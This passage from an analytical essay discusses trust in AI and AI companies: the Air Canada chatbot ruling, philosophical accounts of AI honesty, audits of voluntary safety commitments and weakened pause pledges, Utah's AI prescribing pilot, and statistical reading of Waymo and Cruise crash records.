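Moffatt did not check the chatbot's answer against the airline's other page. On an account by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, which Durán and Pozzi also discuss, reliance becomes trust when a person relies on something without checking it. A doctor who has just started using an AI system checks its recommendations. Once it has done well enough for long enough, she follows them without checking, and so trusts it. Moffatt trusted the chatbot in this sense, and Rivers found it reasonable to rely on its answer.

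Durán and Pozzi object that people also stop checking things they merely rely on. Few people, for example, test a lamp before sitting down to read. The account describes Moffatt's behavior well, but it gives the chatbot no duties, so it cannot explain why Moffatt was entitled to complain.

Durán and Pozzi also describe how to judge whether an AI system is reliable without understanding its inner workings. People can look at how its developers tested it, whether its design follows good scientific practice, and how it has fared when experts examined it. They acknowledge that a system can pass these checks and still tell a patient with cancer that she is healthy.

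Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 999 questions in 1,000 correctly. Every customer then has good reason to rely on it, including the one who gets the wrong answer, but the record doesn't compensate her. Customers can use a track record to judge how often things go wrong, but they need a commitment to know what they can demand, and from whom, if they are the unlucky ones.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, suggest using "trust" in two related but separate senses, one for people and one for AI. Trust in AI, in their sense, reflects the ethical choices involved in designing and using a system. They are responding to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI and called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Under this proposal, Moffatt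 could call the chatbot untrustworthy without believing that it owed them anything. But a customer who reads "I'm sorry for your loss" on a screen may not distinguish the two senses.

### Honesty and being a person

Some philosophers attribute a little agency to AI systems. Georg Starke and colleagues, also cited in Durán and Pozzi's survey, compare AI systems to the Berlin key, which a tenant cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps to enforce the rule that tenants must lock up, so in a weak sense it acts. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this kind of agency is enough to make a system responsible for anything.

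In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) define an honest act as one that gives another party good reason to trust you to cooperate in whatever you are doing together. Trusting or distrusting someone is a way of treating them as a person, so on this definition a system can be honest or dishonest only if it is appropriate to treat it as a person. They are not persuaded by Simion and Kelp that a mere tool can have commitments.

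They take no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person, but they ask developers to be consistent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be safe partly because it had no agency. Such a system could be reliable, as a calculator is, but not honest. By contrast, Anthropic describes its model Claude as having a character, so it can consistently ask Claude to be honest.

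Air Canada's chatbot gave a false answer, but not a dishonest one if it was only a tool. A person who gave the same answer could have been dishonest even without intending to deceive. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think an honest speaker asserts only what she has adequate evidence for. She also avoids a statement if she has reason to think the listener would not rely on it, given what is at stake for them and how weak her evidence is. A customer about to spend over $1,600 on flights has a lot at stake, so a clerk who guessed at the refund policy would be dishonest by this standard.

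They also worry that nobody has settled the role of a general-purpose chatbot, which people use as a friend, a doctor and a research assistant, roles with different standards of honesty. An airline's chatbot has a narrower role. In one of their examples, a creationist who teaches evolution accurately is not being dishonest, because she is speaking as a teacher and her private beliefs do not matter in class. Likewise, the chatbot's answers about fares are the airline's answers, whatever the chatbot may or may not believe.

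Whether the chatbot is a person therefore matters less to Moffatt than it first seems. A passenger cannot settle that question before booking a flight, and the airline owes her the same either way. Being a person would not be enough to make the chatbot's promise useful, either. An honest stranger with no money and no address may sincerely promise to repay a loan and be unable to.

### Letting an AI system be bound in its own name

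A legislature could try to give an AI system what that stranger lacks. A company can sign contracts, own property and lose a lawsuit even though it isn't a human being, and its creditors can take what it owns. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The EU has not adopted the idea.

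In a simple version, an airline would deposit $10,000 in its chatbot's name. Customers with valid claims could draw on it and would know the money was there. But the money would come from the airline, and losing it would give the chatbot no reason to be more careful. The deposit would be a guarantee from the airline, limited to $10,000.

A more ambitious version would let an AI agent earn and keep money, and use it to make contracts. The diamond dealers' arithmetic shows how far this money could support the agent's promises. If the agent makes $200 a month and has a 98 per cent chance each month of still being in business the next, its future trade is worth $9,800, so it would lose by cheating for any smaller sum. If its operator is likely to replace it soon, and the chance is only 80 per cent, its future trade is worth $800.

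Such an agent would have something like an interest of its own in keeping its word, as Hardin's account requires. This assumes that it has goals that money helps it achieve and that it takes future losses into account. Ryan would deny that losing money matters to an AI system at all. The system might not need feelings to respond to the loss, but taking its money deters it only if it does respond.

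The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Durán and Pozzi quote, warns that "malicious actors" will try to escape liability by blaming their software's autonomy. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a legal person with $500 in assets, the airline's argument might have succeeded, and Moffatt could have recovered no more than $500. A legislature could prevent this by making both the company and the AI system liable. But the system's liability would add little for customers when a solvent company was already liable. It would help them more when the operator was bankrupt or impossible to find, though it would also be hard then to make sure that the system had any money.

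It is also unclear which AI system would owe the debt after an update. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes that a retrained system remains the same system if it performs the same function, has to meet the same standards of trustworthiness, and meets them to a compatible degree. This test is sensible for deciding whether a hospital is still using the system it approved, but it would work badly for debts. If an airline made its chatbot much more accurate after a complaint, the result might count as a different system, and the one that owed the customer money would no longer exist.

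A public register could give each system a number that it keeps through every update, just as a company remains the same company when its staff change. But an operator could shut down a system that owed money and start an identical copy under a new number. To prevent that, the law would have to hold the operator responsible.

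## Whether AI companies have kept their promises

Air Canada's commitment to Jake Moffatt concerned one refund, and a tribunal could work out what the airline owed. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made much broader promises, to governments and to the public, about how they will test their systems and when they will stop. If an AI system has no commitments of its own, people who depend on it might still trust its maker if the maker has made commitments and usually keeps them. Outsiders have checked three sets of these promises, all voluntary: those companies made to the White House from 2023, those they made in Seoul in 2024, and the safety policies they wrote for themselves.

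### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to have outsiders do the same. They agreed to share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy) and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

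The White House created no means of checking whether companies kept these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, taken word for word from the text. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

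| Company | Items met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

(The paper prints 37 per cent for Adobe, but its averages only work out if Adobe scored 50.)

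The average score was 53 per cent. A company lost a point whenever the researchers found no public evidence that it had kept a commitment, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so the average doesn't mean that companies broke nearly half their promises. On protecting model weights, for example, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had excellent security that they preferred not to describe, and others hardly develop models of their own.

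Some points were easy to get. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them make no models that produce either and got full marks by default. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise the models. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

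The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with safety. They may have been doing most of what they committed to even before signing. Because the public evidence leaves this uncertain, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed after signing.

### Why vague wording matters

Wang and colleagues found some of the promises almost impossible to judge, such as companies' commitments "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two organisations in that field, but another scorer could reasonably have withheld it because the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

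A company cannot earn trust by keeping a promise if nobody could tell whether it had broken it. In an invented example, half of 100 companies are sincere about safety, and all 100 promise to publish a safety policy by a certain date. Of the 50 sincere companies, 45 publish on time, as do 15 of the 50 insincere ones. A company that publishes on time therefore has a 75 per cent chance of being sincere (45 in 60), while one that misses the date has a 12.5 per cent chance (5 in 40). If all 100 instead promise to "advance privacy", and every company can point to something that counts, they all appear to keep the promise and an observer learns nothing about which are sincere. The same is true whenever sincere and insincere companies are equally likely to look as if they have kept their word.

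Vague commitments also make a company harder to distrust, because people can't easily believe it will break a commitment if nobody can say what would count as breaking it.

### The promise made in Seoul

The Seoul commitments were more precise. Sixteen companies signed them in May 2024, and each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and describe what it would do if it could not. In extreme cases, companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and companies may change their approach later if they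 publish their reasons.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety policy by the date it promised. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories, and twelve companies had published policies by 2025. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the signatories at the deadline and found that most, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise.

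Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined nine companies in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Meta and xAI had published frameworks by then, but Mistral and Z.ai (which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu) had not.

| Company | Signed in Seoul, May 2024 | Published framework, June 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
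| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F for their safety frameworks, but only Mistral broke a promise made in Seoul. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, though it has signed other safety commitments. A cautious customer might rely on neither company, but has an extra reason to distrust Mistral.

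Seven outside experts set the grades by judging evidence on 37 indicators, and each could weight the indicators as they saw fit. They relied mostly on public documents and on the companies' survey answers, which the institute could not verify. The institute also has strong views. When it released the grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades are therefore informed opinions rather than plain facts like Mistral's lack of a framework.

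### What the companies' own policies commit them to

Companies keep the Seoul promise only if the frameworks they publish have the promised contents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores measure what the frameworks committed companies to do, rather than what the companies did. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores don't only reflect the difficulty of holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power.

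Most of the twelve frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. All of them scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

A California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, a penalty these promises did not carry before. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies some reason to make their next frameworks vaguer, since a promise to "consider" a pause is very hard to violate.

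### How the pledges to pause were weakened

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

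Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It also said that governments had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

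The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It introduces a list of safety targets that Anthropic calls "public goals" rather than "hard commitments", and Anthropic will grade its own progress on them. It also requires Anthropic to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

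Three other companies have moved in the same direction, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, which it last updated in April 2026. Meta, which issued a new framework that month, has also backed away from pausing. The institute reports that some of the four companies cited competitors' conduct. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. The same four companies once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed that position between 2024 and 2026.

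Under the Seoul text, a company may revise its approach if it publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did in February. It is harder to say whether every signatory has done so for every revision. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic's revision no doubt attracted headlines partly because its original pledge was clear enough for people to notice its removal.

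### Whether a pledge that can be rewritten is a commitment

Changed circumstances sometimes excuse people from their promises. If I have agreed to drive a friend to the airport and the road floods, she has no reason to feel betrayed, especially if I ring her the night before. Anthropic can make a similar case, because it changed its policy before reaching the higher levels of capability and explained that the world may be no safer if one careful company pauses while less careful ones carry on.

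A difficulty is a weaker excuse for breaking a promise if the company foresaw it. Anthropic says that when it wrote the original policy, it recognised that it would probably be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would be helping by then. Competition is also a weak excuse for any company to drop a promise to pause. A company loses little by pausing when everyone else has stopped too, so the promise matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, which is also when the company will most want to drop it.

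Whether a revisable promise binds anyone depends on when it takes effect. A shop can change its refund policy for future customers, but it still owes refunds to people who bought under the old one. A pledge to pause has no effect until a model approaches the threshold. If the company can withdraw the pledge the week before, nobody can hold it to pausing. On Hawley's account, such a pledge is closer to a statement of present intentions than to a commitment. This applies to all four companies, and did so even before any of them revised their policies, because the Seoul text already allowed revision.

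A revisable policy can still be useful, because outsiders can hold the company to the policy's specific commitments while it is in force. If Anthropic went a year without a risk report, anyone could see that it had broken its word. A company could also strengthen a pause pledge by promising to announce any weakening at least a year before it took effect. The company would then be bound for at least that year, and critics would have time to object.

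By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would act only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. A conditional promise can still be a commitment, as in any contract for sale. But these proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so nobody could yet say that a company had broken its promise.

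### What people say about AI and how much they use it

Few people follow revisions of safety policies, but surveys in 2026 found that many people doubt those who run technology companies. In *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, Ludwig (2026) reports that 33 per cent of American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in November had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests. This was lower than for the other groups the survey asked about, though the question was not specifically about AI companies.

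Attitudes to the technology itself are more mixed and depend on the question. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose several words from a list. Fifty-four per cent chose "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 38 per cent "skeptical". None of these words quite measures trust, since a person can be cautious about AI in general and still believe that one company will keep its word. In an October poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026).

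Meanwhile, Americans are using AI more. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) describes a survey from 1 to 5 October in which 46 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably. Fifty-six per cent used it every week, seven points more than in December 2025. Of those with an unfavourable view, 35 per cent reported using it.

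British surveys show a similar gap. In April 2026, King's College London's *AI and the future of work* surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 or over. Forty-eight per cent agreed that they would rather avoid AI, but 43 per cent expected to use it in future and only 26 per cent did not. In a December 2025 survey by YouGov, 18 per cent of British adults trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72 per cent would not trust AI to act for them without their approval. That same month, Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026) found that 69 per cent used AI tools, although 75 per cent were concerned about irresponsible use. Many people may be using AI for tasks where a mistake does little harm, or where they can check the result.

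Heavy use is therefore poor evidence of trust, but it affects the consequences of breaking a promise. Diamond dealers knew a defaulter by sight and shunned him, but in the Navigator survey 65 per cent of Americans were unfamiliar with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 83 per cent with Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. If customers don't know who runs a company and keep using its products even when they dislike the technology, the company has little to fear from them when it weakens a safety policy. It may have more to fear from regulators and from the engineers it hopes to hire. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects either group.

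King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42 per cent of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because they worried about privacy and security. But 70 per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI, so they could not refuse to deal at all the way the diamond dealers did.

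## Driverless taxis and a prescribing system: trust from counted outcomes

Anyone can count how often a driverless taxi crashes, while few people could say what an AI company has promised about pausing development. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its taxis' crash counts and compares the taxis with human drivers. Utah is collecting a much shorter record of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. A machine can build up such a record without making any commitments, and a good enough record can give people reason to rely on the machine whatever they think of the company behind it.

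### What a clean record can prove

A hundred successes in a row rule out a high failure rate, because a system that failed once in ten cases would almost never have such a run. They do not prove that the system never fails, because one that fails once in 200 cases on average still has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 100 cases without a failure.

Statisticians turn this into a limit. If each case fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, they reject any failure rate that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they cannot reject is the solution of

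(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 clean cases, then, the failure rate is below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and after 500 it is below about 0.6 per cent. These are pessimistic limits. The courier formula, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives a best guess of about 1 per cent after 100 clean cases. A single failure among the *n* cases raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

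The rule assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, that failures do not cluster, and that somebody notices and records every failure.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began a one-year pilot in Utah on 5 October 2026. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and within about fifteen minutes an AI system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the company says no state regulator had previously authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions. Nolla plans to reduce physicians' role in stages.

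| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Not stated |

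Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving the first prescriptions and daily reviews in the second stage. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers the next 500 or so patients, which would make about 600 in all.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If the first 100 patients come to no serious harm, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3 per cent on the rate of such harm, and 500 patients would lower that limit to 0.6 per cent. Even a rate of 0.6 per cent would mean serious harm to 60 of every 10,000 patients, which would be unacceptable for an acne cream. The true rate is probably far lower, but the evidence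 for that comes from doctors' decades of experience with these treatments rather than from 500 patients in Utah.

The first stage also tests the AI system and the physicians together. If the system chose a harmful treatment and a physician stopped it, the count of adverse events would stay at zero. The more useful figure from this stage is how often physicians disagree with the system. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in earlier cases. At exactly 96 per cent agreement, physicians would disagree with about 20 of the 500 prescriptions in the second stage, after patients had received them.

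Many disagreements may not matter much, because physicians also disagree with one another. In a separate Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Early reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board. Most disagreements involved mild risks, and the system tended to be too cautious.

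In the third stage, the reviewers could take months to notice a new fault. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are wrong in ways patients do not notice. A reviewer who checks a random tenth of all prescriptions has a 59 per cent chance of missing all five. Over six months the chance of missing every error falls to about 4 per cent, but by then 30 patients have received a wrong prescription.

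### What protects the patient before there is a record

Utah relies on other safeguards besides the counts. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments for adults, and it does not handle severe acne. Patients can message a physician at any time, and anyone who needs other medication goes to Nolla's clinicians.

The company has also accepted commitments that patients can hold it to. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. A patient physically harmed by the treatment can still seek any remedy that the agreement does not expressly waive. The state declines to endorse the technology, and Nolla may not imply otherwise in its advertising.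 Under these terms, Nolla would find it hard to copy Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. These protections cover even the first patient, before the system has a track record.

Utah may soon apply stricter terms to every such system. In November 2026 the state's AI office published a draft law that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating each output before it reaches the patient. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, does not count. By that definition, physicians stop meaningfully reviewing Nolla's prescriptions after the first 100 patients. The draft would still let such systems operate under a temporary agreement with the state, but no agreement could waive malpractice liability. A patient could sue anyone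 who controlled the system, including its developer, and recover the full amount from any one of them.

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the federal position is less clear. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission first.

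There is no agreed standard for how good a record must be. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether an algorithm that detects sepsis should be 95, 80 or 70 per cent accurate, and answered, "we don't know". *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) also reports that Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April. In November a practitioner was still authorising every renewal.

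### How many miles without a death

Deaths on the road are so rare that a clean record takes very long to build. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a driverless fleet would need

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

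without a single death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. To show that the fleet was 20 per cent *better* than human drivers, they calculated, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling rides to the public.

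Waymo has since put far more than 100 cars on the road. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo, which is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for. But those miles were not free of deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, and one person died. That death is very weak evidence of how well Waymo's software drives, but a fair count has to include it, because the human death rate also includes people killed when someone else ran into them. A fleet needs about 435 million miles to pass the same test with one death, and about 578 million with two.

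### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can draw conclusions from them sooner. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
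| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo itself or the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent less frequent, and those that injured cyclists 86 per cent.

Waymo's researchers calculated human crash rates from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes. They also raised the human injury rate, because federal researchers estimate that the police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

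The result for serious injuries is less precise than it looks, because it depends on very few crashes. Waymo's rates imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent. Even an 85 per cent reduction would be a very large improvement.

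The numbers are smaller still in individual cities. Waymo reports "100 per cent" fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. The 3/*n* rule gives an approximate 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate of serious crashes in each city.

| City | Driverless miles | Highest serious-crash rate consistent with none so far, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
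|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo has clearly done better than human drivers in Los Angeles, but has only just passed the test in Austin. In Atlanta its taxis have had no serious crashes so far. That could happen even if they caused such crashes more often than people do, though Waymo's good record elsewhere makes a higher rate unlikely.

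The taxis also avoid some kinds of crash better than others. They had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 in rear-end collisions, compared with an expected 169. In many of the rear-end collisions, a human driver may have run into a taxi that had braked, but Waymo's figures do not separate these from collisions in which the taxi hit the vehicle ahead.

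### Who did the sums, and what critics say

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals. It takes its crash counts from reports that it must by law send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, but they have to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

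According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the taxis drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day either, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

People also disagree about whom to compare the taxis with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo defends this because it wants to measure how its taxis change the roads as they are, and because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. That is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but less useful to a careful, sober driver deciding whether to leave her own car at home, since she is already safer than average. Waymo has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a harder test, which compares the taxis' insurance claims with those of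 people driving the latest cars.

### Failures that leave no injuries

Waymo has also made mistakes that barely affect its injury rate. In May 2025 it recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles because they kept hitting gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The Austin school district had reported about twenty violations, including several after Waymo thought it had fixed the fault. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

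No child was hurt in those incidents, so they did not add to the count of injuries. A driver who dangerously passes a stopped school bus twenty times may hit no one through luck, and an injury count cannot distinguish that luck from careful driving. That same month, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

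Many driverless taxis can also fail at once. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymo taxis stopped in the street. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less independently, but a fleet runs the same software and can meet the same unfamiliar situation on the same evening. A city can therefore infer less from millions of uneventful miles than the 3/*n* rule suggests, because the cars that drove them never faced that situation together.

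Software updates raise a similar difficulty. Waymo's cars drove most of their 271 million miles on earlier versions of the software. Those miles still count as evidence about the current version if each version is at least as good as the last. Waymo holds that a good record does not establish that a new version is safe enough to release. It decides that beforehand through separate tests and a written safety case, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process worked.

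### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In 2023 it reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers in similar conditions.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The human driver fled.

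Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it saw video only up to the first stop and learned of the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise then hired to investigate concluded that its staff had meant to play all of it but had internet problems, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about it. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators, but they blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

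The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars to correct the fault. Its chief executive resigned and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

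### The crash or the concealment

All three penalties were for what Cruise told regulators, not for hitting the woman. But they came to only about $2.1 million, a tiny part of what GM lost. The suspension did far more damage, and the DMV said it imposed it both because the cars were not safe for the public and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

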